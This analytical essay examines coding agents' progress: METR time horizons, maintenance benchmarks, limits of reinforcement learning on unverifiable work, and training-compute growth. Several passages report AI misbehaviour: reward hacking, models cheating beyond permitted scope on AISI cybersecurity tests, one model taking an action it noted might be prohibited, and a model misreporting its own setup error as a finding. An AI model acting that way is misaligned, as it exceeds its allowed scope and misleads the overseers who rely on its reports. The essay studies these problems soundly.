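| Success on an 8-hour task | 9% | 26% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | about 30 seconds | about 15 seconds |

The half-life model and the Weibull curve give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of eight, or almost 11 months of progress at the current pace. The 25-minute figure is also not fully independent evidence. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds that 80% horizons may be off by a factor of ten. His model allows some tasks to be much harder than others of the same length, so the 80% horizon on a typical task is quite different from the 80% horizon across all tasks.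 Naam compares 80% horizons, so the size of the gap he finds between tests and company work is also less certain.

The half-life model fails more clearly at predicting the results of repeated attempts. In METR's six runs per task, GPT-5 both succeeded and failed on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. If it had the same half-life on every task, it would have done so on more than 90% of them. An agent's success thus depends much more on which task it gets than on chance during a run.

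Such differences between tasks can also make the risk of failure seem to fall during a task when it does not. Zhao proves that a curve like GPT-5's could come from a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk. For example, suppose GPT-5's half-life were 20 hours on half of all tasks and 40 minutes on the other half. It would succeed on 82% of 25-minute tasks and 51% of tasks lasting 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the real figures. If it attempted each of the longer tasks six times, it would succeed every time on 31% of them and fail every time on 28%, again close to what METR saw. The risk would seem to fall because the long tasks an agent had nearly finished would mostly be ones that suited it from the start.

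Zhao also found evidence against a fixed risk of error per step. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. The task was artificial, and much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, but the result suggests that an agent's record on short jobs can overstate how well it will do the same work as part of a long job.

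For a company, an agent that fails the same tasks every time is worse than one that fails at random. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent could try six times, keep a version that passed the tests and succeed on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's actual pattern of failures, six attempts solve only about two thirds. Engineers would have to do the remaining third until a better model came along, although a company that learned to recognise those tasks in advance could safely hand over many of the others.

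*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate is the wrong standard for human-level performance, because people themselves fall short of it on long tasks. If skilled engineers finish only 40% of the hardest tasks, an agent that finishes 40% has caught up with them, even though its 50% horizon is still shorter than those tasks. Judged against human success rates, agents are approaching human level faster than METR's trend suggests. The post's estimate of when agents would reach human level moved from early to late 2026 when it used a stronger human baseline, so this comparison depends on good data about people.

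### What could hide a plateau

Most of these errors shift the date of a milestone by months. A constant error in human times shifts it by about four months, and errors in the estimates for long tasks might shift it by most of a year. None of them accounts for all of the growth. For error to produce the whole rise from one hour to 40 hours, the human times for the newest tasks would have to be about 40 times too long.

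The measurements are much worse at showing whether growth has recently stopped. Suppose agents had stopped improving at Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, and each later estimate had the same interval of about 5 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would take nine months to pass 66 hours, and until then each new estimate would be consistent with both continued growth and a halt. Combining results from several agents would help unless they all shared the same error. Moss found that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

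A plateau could stay hidden for longer if estimates of human time became more inflated as tasks got longer, or if tasks beyond 30 hours stopped getting harder with length. Ability scores that do not use human times would help expose both errors. Nguyen and Fithian's scores rose in step with METR's horizons through May 2026, but they are only a partial check because their statistical model uses human times to help estimate each task's difficulty. Undetected cheating would be harder to expose, because it can raise scores on any test graded by a program. More careful timing and better statistics also cannot reveal a plateau in work that the tests leave out.

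## What do coding agents still do worse than engineers?

The tests behind the time-horizon trend give agents one complete specification and use a program to score the result. Agents have done much worse when researchers changed those conditions, for example by asking a project's maintainers to judge the code or making agents keep building on their own earlier work. Newer models are catching up quickly on some of these tests and hardly at all on others.

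### Code that passes the tests

METR asked open-source maintainers to review agents' fixes from SWE-bench Verified and found that the maintainers would reject about half of those that passed the tests. If the same share applied to the best score of August 2025, 75%, maintainers would accept fewer than 40% of the fixes.

Tests check what a program does with particular inputs, but a maintainer also cares whether a change fits the rest of the code and whether the next person will understand it. A fix that handles only the case in the bug report can pass every test and still leave the underlying fault in place.

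Some of the rejected repairs may have been nearly good enough. A human contributor normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, while an agent on SWE-bench submits once, without feedback. The figure also describes agents from about 2025, since METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already lists this research as forthcoming. METR would need new reviews to say how often maintainers would reject the work of today's models.

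### Building on their own code

Bad structure does most of its harm later, when somebody has to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems, each given in three to eight stages. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add support for two more programming languages, a more advanced kind of search, automatic fixes and finally three further languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules into every part of the first version must then rewrite much of the program.

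At each stage, the agent continues from its own code but without the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it did before. It sees a description of what the program should do and some examples, but never the tests.

None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the 196 stages. This measure is strict because each stage includes all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages. It passed the core tests, which cover only what the description explicitly mentions or shows, in 66.8%. It usually did what the description asked for but often missed cases that a careful engineer would have inferred.

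Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the structure of the code changed. Their measure of *erosion* starts from the number of separate paths through each function, known as its cyclomatic complexity. A function with no decisions in it has one path, and each "if" adds another. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds every new feature to the big function until it has a complexity of 40 and 225 lines, erosion rises to 600/800, or 0.75.

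Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one program, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It added a nearly identical pair of branches for each new option, where an engineer would have written one shared helper. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs.

The researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects for comparison. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the human projects averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so human code decays too, but less often. The paper also reports that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step, but the steps are hardly comparable. Even late in a problem, a stage changes about 30% of the program's lines, while a single change to a large open-source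 project usually affects a tiny part of it.

Instructions can prevent much of the untidiness. When GPT-5.5 was told which bad patterns to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But the instructions also reduced the share of stages it fully passed from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, the code started cleaner but still got worse from stage to stage.

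It is less certain that bad structure caused the failed tests. Across all models, the share of stages in which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as problems went on, and the cost per stage more than doubled. But the later requirements may have been harder. Separating the two causes would require giving agents the same late task with clean starting code.

### Maintaining someone else's codebase

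On another benchmark, *SWE-Milestone* (formerly EvoClaw), agents score over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they develop a codebase continuously (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) incorrectly calls these scores success rates.

Deng and colleagues grouped the changes in the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone has one purpose, and the average milestone requires modifying 27 files. In the continuous version of the test, an agent works through a project's milestones on a single copy of the code, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. In the isolated version, the agent starts each milestone from the code as the human developers had left it.

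The score combines two fractions. *Recall* is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass. *Precision* falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Say a milestone has 17 new tests, about the average. An agent that gets 12 of them to pass and breaks nothing scores 83%. If it also breaks 20 old tests, it scores 51%, even though 20 is only about 0.3% of the more than 6,000 old tests in a typical milestone.

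A score of 38% can therefore mean that an agent built most of what the milestone required and did some damage along the way. The best model completed only 13% of milestones by the stricter standard of passing every test, old and new. Cao's figures overstate how often agents succeed at continuous work, but agents do score lower when milestones come in sequence than when each is isolated. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on isolated milestones and 21% on the same milestones in sequence.

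The milestones were the same, so the difference must come from the agents' earlier changes to the code. Recall kept rising at a nearly steady rate as the projects went on, so agents could still build new features. Precision levelled off because old errors spread to later milestones faster than agents repaired them. At the online shop, such an agent would add instalments, then gift cards, then subscriptions, while the nightly report, refunds and the second checkout stopped working one after another.

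*SWE-EVO* (2025), another maintenance benchmark, would miss this kind of failure. Its tasks are as large as a whole software release, but as Deng and colleagues point out, it resets the codebase for each one.

Cao thinks the gap is temporary because it comes from weaknesses in memory, handling long contexts and checking results, which researchers are working on. Deng and colleagues' analysis gives this some support, since agents performed better when they explored the codebase before changing it and tested their work regularly. Many companies already refuse to release a change that breaks an existing test, and the same rule would catch some of the agents' errors before they spread. It would not catch damage to code that no test covers, such as the shop's finance script.

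### Work without a full specification

Both maintenance benchmarks still specify exactly what the agent should build. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho instead proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do and repeatedly testing how well AI does them. He tried this with tasks from his own job, and the agents failed all of them.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on other jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the outputs against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output.

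The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An engineer who mistook a faulty test setup for a fault in the product could leave a team working on the wrong problem for weeks.

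No model met the employee standard in Hong's November test either, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying what mattered in the results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would limit any system in which agents review one another, because a reviewer that shared it would approve the worse version.

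METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found similar weaknesses. It included some tasks that depend on judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation, unlike scoring philosophy, is quite close to an engineer's job. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a bad solution could pass, just as whoever wrote the shop's ticket had to decide what its tests should cover.

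METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest recent model, in September. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

Agents have made much faster progress on freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

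The index covers 240 projects in 23 fields, according to Hong and colleagues' article, so only part of it is software. A reader's comment under the article says that in the early results, 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Freelance projects also suit agents better than most jobs do, because the client has already written down what is wanted and the freelancer is usually finished once the work is delivered. The index is therefore closer to a test of whether agents can match people on individual tasks in many trades than of whether they can do a whole job in one.

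### What large projects require

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, who co-founded the start-up behind Google Docs, gives a reason to expect a lasting gap between agents and engineers. An engineer who finishes one part of a large project also gains a slightly better understanding of the problem, or a handy way of testing similar code. Twenty such small lessons may lead the engineer to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each part and then forgets it, nobody learns these lessons, even if the agents do every part well.

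Newman compares two projects of his own. The first version of Google Docs took three people about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, fix problems as they came up and leave the long-term consequences for later. Scalyr, a company whose software searched huge volumes of computer logs, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. With thousands of servers to run, they could not just fix faults one at a time. Somebody had to look over a month of problems, spot what many of them had in common and find one safe change that would prevent those. When the company lost its largest customer, its leaders spent months choosing a new direction, and the engineers then rebuilt the system over several years in manageable steps.

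He concludes that the skills an agent needs to complete a one-year project will not be enough for a much larger one. He is responding to forecasters who expect that an agent able to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them for a month could keep going for as long as necessary. He thinks software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can handle projects of 100 person-years.

Newman used METR's trend to estimate when that might be. He counted about 16 doublings from the two-hour horizon of the time to 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours. At seven months each, agents would get there in early 2035. Moving from succeeding half the time to full competence would perhaps take a few more years. The same calculation now gives an earlier date. From a 40-hour horizon, agents would need log₂(200,000/40), or 12.3, more doublings, and at 3.6 months each they would reach 200,000 hours in summer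 2030.

But Newman's own argument is a reason to distrust this date. The tasks behind the trend are self-contained, so agents could reach a longer horizon without gaining the skills he describes. They would probably gain some of these skills, because an agent cannot debug a complicated system for a week without remembering what it has already tried. But they may not gain the ability to learn from one job to the next. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this ability by having models play a complex board game repeatedly, and in July 2026 Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience.

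Two projects from one career are also weak evidence for a general rule. Choosing a new direction for Scalyr was partly a decision about what to sell, and people could keep making such decisions under full automation. Many useful software projects are also much smaller than these two. A reader who does research on language models told Newman in a reply that projects in that field typically take three or four months and rarely more than nine. The reader expected that AI could do medium-sized ones by 2028. So agents might take over much of AI research while large, old systems still need engineers.

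### Do newer models close the gaps?

People who expect progress to continue reply that each of these weaknesses shrinks with every new model. Several of the tests allow a direct check, because researchers have run successive models from the same company on them:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone, continuous score | Claude Opus 4.5: 26% | Claude Opus 4.6: 36% |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex: 13% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 29% |
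| | Gemini 3 Pro: 24% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 23% |
| SlopCodeBench, stages fully passed | Claude Opus 4.5: 9.2% | Claude Opus 4.7: 8.2% |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex: 9.7% | GPT-5.5: 14.8% |
| SlopCodeBench, erosion (lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.70 | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.76 |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex: 0.73 | GPT-5.5: 0.49 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |
| | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
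| Remote Labor Index | Best agent of October 2025: 2.5% | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |

The reply holds for most of these pairs, with clear exceptions. On SlopCodeBench, OpenAI's models closed about three fifths of the distance to the human average for erosion, while Anthropic's moved further away from it. Over the same period, the share of stages in which Anthropic's models passed the core tests rose from 58% to 66%, so greater ability does not automatically produce cleaner code. Cleaner code may depend on whether developers train for it, which they could do because a program can measure both erosion and broken tests.

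The maintenance results are also out of date. The newest models in the two papers are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which came out before the agents that reached a time horizon of a working week. If either benchmark is run again, the most useful thing to learn would probably be whether those agents also maintain code better.

One company's score on Epoch AI's tasks rose 17 points between October and November, while the other's did not change. The two rounds may not have used identical tasks, because Epoch AI removes a task once a model can do it. It had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect people to keep handing over tasks this way, each as soon as AI meets the full standard for it. Until then, a company could see a model's average score rise from 65% to 82%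 and still have to correct every piece of work.

The largest gain was on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results. This counts against the idea that agents improve only at tasks a program can grade. In the same table from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, so Fable 5.2 succeeds roughly twice as often as models that were only a few months old.

The reported results for METR's judgement tasks do not separate older models from newer ones. When no model produces a useful evaluation, they all score zero, even if their designs are getting better. There is also no comparison of older and newer models on Newman's large projects, because no benchmark has agents run a system for years while its customers, its purpose and the people around it change.

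## Can training improve work that has no automatic check?

Coding agents became good at programming largely through reinforcement learning, which worked because tests can score each attempt within seconds and at almost no cost. No test can show whether a design is sound, whether the team should build something else first, or whether the code will be easy to change in three years. If models improve only at work that developers can score, they will become excellent at completing tickets but remain mediocre at the rest of an engineer's job.

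The best technical argument for a capability plateau is that training may not improve work that has no automatic check. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, argues that the easier it is to check the results of a job, the more readily AI can take it over, The Decoder reports. In his view, skill at work that is hard to check has to come from weaker kinds of training or from lucky generalisation.

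In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks where else developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far improvement in graded areas spills over into other work. The argument for a plateau depends on there being few other such areas and little spillover. The cost of reinforcement learning, which is high even where tests exist, also gives the argument some support.

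### What one attempt teaches

When a model learns by predicting text, it gets a correction at every token, because the next token shows whether the prediction was right. Toby Ord estimates how much this can teach in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4 has about 10¹² adjustable values, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and its developer trained it on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives about three bits of storage per token. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

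In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a whole attempt before it gets any correction. If its chance of passing is *P*, the result carries at most this many bits:

*H*(*P*) = −*P* × log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) × log₂(1 − *P*)

A pass-or-fail result provides, on average, one bit of information when the model passes half the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. At three bits per token, 30,000 tokens of ordinary text could provide 90,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail result for an attempt of the same length provides at most one on average. The result also doesn't show which steps mattered. Training strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones, and it takes many attempts for their effects to average out.

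Longer tasks cost more per attempt, and beyond a certain length the agent rarely passes them. Ord's half-life model gives a rough idea of the combined effect for an agent with a 40-hour time horizon:

| Task length | Chance of passing | Most that one attempt can teach | Hours of work attempted per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 50% | 1 bit | 40 |
| 80 hours | 25% | 0.81 bits | 99 |
| 160 hours | 6% | 0.34 bits | 474 |
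| 400 hours | 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 35,800 |

A task ten times as long takes about 900 times as much compute per bit of information. The Weibull curve that fits GPT-5 predicts more success on long tasks, which lowers the factor to about 40. Under either curve, it is more efficient for a developer to train on tasks near the agent's current horizon and lengthen them as the agent improves. The compute per bit then grows only as fast as the horizon, but at the current pace that is still tenfold a year, unless agents learn to do the same work with fewer tokens.

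Epoch AI's 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600. Sixteen such attempts would cost about $41,600 and, if scored only as pass or fail, would give the model at most 16 bits of information. Scoring by the number of tests passed could raise the maximum from one bit per attempt to about 11 for a program with 2,001 tests, like the one Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for the same inefficiency in OpenAI's published benchmark results. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He argued that developers had managed such increases only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases would soon be impractical.

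Ord wrote both essays in 2025, when the best time horizons were two or three hours. The best horizons have since reached a working week, so the inefficiency has not stopped progress yet. One reason may be that some bits of information are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a web page is names, dates and turns of phrase, whereas from the result of an attempt it learns whether the approach worked, which is exactly what the developer wants it to learn. Finished text also rarely shows how its author noticed and corrected mistakes.

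Developers can also get more out of each attempt. They can train a second network to predict, partway through, whether an attempt will succeed, and stop those likely to fail. Or they can let the model search at length for a better answer and then train it to produce that answer directly, which again gives the model a correction at every token. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in roughly this way. But each of these methods needs a way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

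### When the score is wrong

Reward hacking becomes a bigger problem as developers move to harder tasks, which they have to do to keep improving the model. Suppose one attempt in a hundred passes a test by some trick. Tricks then make up about 2% of the passing attempts on tasks the agent solves honestly half the time, but half of them on tasks it solves honestly one time in a hundred. A trick may also work on thousands of unrelated tasks, so training can strengthen it far more often than any one honest solution.

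Even carefully checked tests have faults. When OpenAI built the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it had three experts check every problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. Another 18.8% had tests for features that nobody had asked for. A developer who used such problems for training would penalize correct work and reward a model for guessing or for remembering the original solution.

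Agents also break rules on tests that measure them after training. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents solving evaluation tasks, including some from SWE-bench Verified, with information they would not have had in realistic use. The Decoder reports that every leading model tried to cheat, without being prompted to, on cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote that an action might be prohibited and then took it anyway.

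METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that some models cheat more than others. Leading developers all use reinforcement learning, so how much a model cheats probably depends partly on how carefully its developer builds training tasks and what the developer does about the cheating it finds.

UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the language model it used to review the runs may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, the institute also warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work. Training could make this problem worse, because penalising only the cheating a developer catches may partly teach the model to avoid detection.

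### Learning on the job

An engineer with six years at the online shop is worth more than an equally clever newcomer because of what they learned in that time. A coding agent learns nothing permanent from a day's work there. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers the lack of this kind of learning one of the main obstacles to replacing employees with AI. He gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company, who learned most of what they know from watching customers, colleagues and mistakes day by day at the first one, and very little from the single bit of information about whether it succeeded.

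One reply is that an agent can keep what it learns as text. Within a run, it can reread its earlier commands and their results, so a fault it found days earlier can guide a repair. In later runs, it can read stored notes, the code's history and the team's messages.

Text has limits as a form of memory over longer periods. If an engineer reads and writes 10,000 words per working day, six years of work come to about 15 million words, a lot to reread before every task. A person or program has to choose what to keep, but the value of a detail often becomes clear only later. For example, an agent that learns that the nightly report is designed for one payment per order has no reason to write that down until the shop decides to offer instalments.

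Further training could make the learning permanent. If a developer regularly trained a model on the records of a company's work, the model would get a correction at every token instead of one bit of feedback per attempt. But new training can damage old skills, a separate version for each customer costs money, and few companies want their internal records in a model that their competitors use. If developers solved these problems, agents would have an advantage over people, because every copy would know what any one copy learned, while an engineer who leaves a company takes that knowledge with them.

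There is little direct evidence so far, and it favours Patel. In July, Epoch AI's repeated board-game test found little learning from experience. The test covers only a small part of what an employee learns, but the game has clear rules and a winner, which should make learning easier than it is at work.

### Scoring work that tests cannot check

One partial answer to Toner's first question, about where else automatic grading is possible, is to have experts write criteria for each task and have another model check the work against them. For the instalment project, the criteria might include stopping later charges after a refund, keeping the payment rules in one place and being able to switch the feature off. Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in scientific research tasks* describes such a scheme in FrontierScience, OpenAI's test of scientific reasoning. A model marks the response to each research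 question out of ten, using a marking scheme that covers the steps as well as the answer. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for a pass or fail.

The marking model's mistakes matter most when good work is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts are good and the marker judges 90% of both good and bad attempts correctly. It accepts 45 good attempts and 95 bad ones, so about two thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are bad. If the errors are random, training still moves in the right direction, because a good attempt is nine times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. Consistent errors are worse, because the model being trained learns to exploit them. Epoch AI's finding that models rate their own output above better human work suggests that some errors are consistent. The marking criteria also cover only what their author thought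 of. For example, whoever wrote the shop's ticket forgot the second checkout.

Developers could instead simulate what happens to the code later. SlopCodeBench already does this on a small scale by having an agent repeatedly extend its own program. If a training task gave the model one score at the end of eight stages, a clumsy design in the first stage would lower the score by making the later stages harder. A longer simulation could have the payment company withdraw its interface, or customers change their minds. Maintainability would then have an automatic check, but each attempt would be as long and expensive as the ones in the table above, and someone would have to simulate customers realistically.

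Real companies also have years of records showing which changes caused failures, which ones engineers reversed and how long the next change took. These outcomes matter most, but they arrive late and depend on many things besides the original change. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same task, whereas these records contain only one outcome per decision, because nobody built the alternative design. The records may be more useful for training a marking model to predict which changes will cause trouble. That model would mark a change in seconds, without waiting years for the outcome.

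AI companies are already trying to move beyond tests. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher discusses a shift in 2026 from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility". Doing this well is expensive. OpenAI says that having trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole, as in its GDPval benchmark, takes a lot of resources.

### Does skill carry over from work that programs can check?

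If skill at verifiable tasks carried over fully to other work, developers would not need new ways to score that work. In the forum thread *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, one participant guessed that a model needs 3 to 10 times as many training examples when they come from a neighbouring, checkable skill. The participant's example was training on more olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. That would delay progress on work that can't be checked automatically, but not stop it. A developer that tripled its training every year would make up a factor of 10 in about two years.

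A gap between a model's scores on checkable and open-ended tasks does not show how much skill carries over from one to the other. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on FrontierScience's olympiad questions and 25% on its open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, but the research tasks may have been harder. Better evidence would be whether scores on real work rise along with test scores.

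OpenAI published data that allow such a comparison on 18 November 2026, in a report on how its researchers use agents. The report estimates how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The top two rows of this table are OpenAI's figures, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The bottom two come from drawing METR's logistic curve through them, taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale as the task length:

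| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take people 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold. The horizon on researchers' real tasks therefore doubled about 70% as often as the horizon on METR's tests. It was also much shorter, at about two hours compared with a working week.

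The 80% horizon hardly moved, although this calculation is less reliable because the data include no tasks as short as that horizon. Naam estimates the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratio to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Progress looks slower at an 80% success rate than at 50%, but a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs at least 80%.

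Much of the unreliability seems to have little to do with task length. In October, success fell only from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. Unclear requests, missing background knowledge and impossible tasks would cause failures at any length. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of all requests. Naam considers impossible tasks as one of the objections to his argument.

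The Rundown AI also points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understate it if they began to hand over harder ones. OpenAI may also have trained its models on work like its own, in which case part of the gain came directly from that training rather than from skills learned on other kinds of work.

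Whether a program can check the work is only part of what makes a task hard for agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Yet much of the inference work is verifiable, because a developer can time the code and compare its output with the correct one.

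Judgement has improved more slowly, or at least less visibly. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 very hard software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. Researchers in OpenAI's report also complained about agents' judgement. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

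The clearest sign of progress in judgement comes from METR's evaluation-design task. Newsroom America reports that no model produced a useful design, but METR's staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish.

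## Can training compute keep growing, and what follows if it slows?

AI developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power to train them. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Growth that fast will probably end within a few years, because the leading developers are taking up a growing share of the world's AI chips and manufacturers cannot expand the supply as quickly. The effect on coding agents would depend on how much of their progress comes from compute.

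### Where the growth comes from

A developer can increase training compute by running more chips at once, using better chips or training for longer. Better chips have accounted for only a small part of the growth. Since 2023, AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year, while the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading model cost $1 billion to train in 2026, a leading model in 2030 would cost about $150 billion.

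Developers have little room left to increase training compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027. Once they stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

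Developers may struggle to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year at a single site. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year, so continuing the fivefold trend would require developers to spread each training run over several sites.

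The fivefold figure is less certain for recent models than for older ones because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Those models include every agent with a time horizon above a few hours. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and the largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

### Why compute cannot keep multiplying

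Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how the leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. The world's total stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could outpace it because other organisations had most of the AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year.

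Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new AI computing power now do, their share reaches 80% in three years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chipmakers expand the world total.

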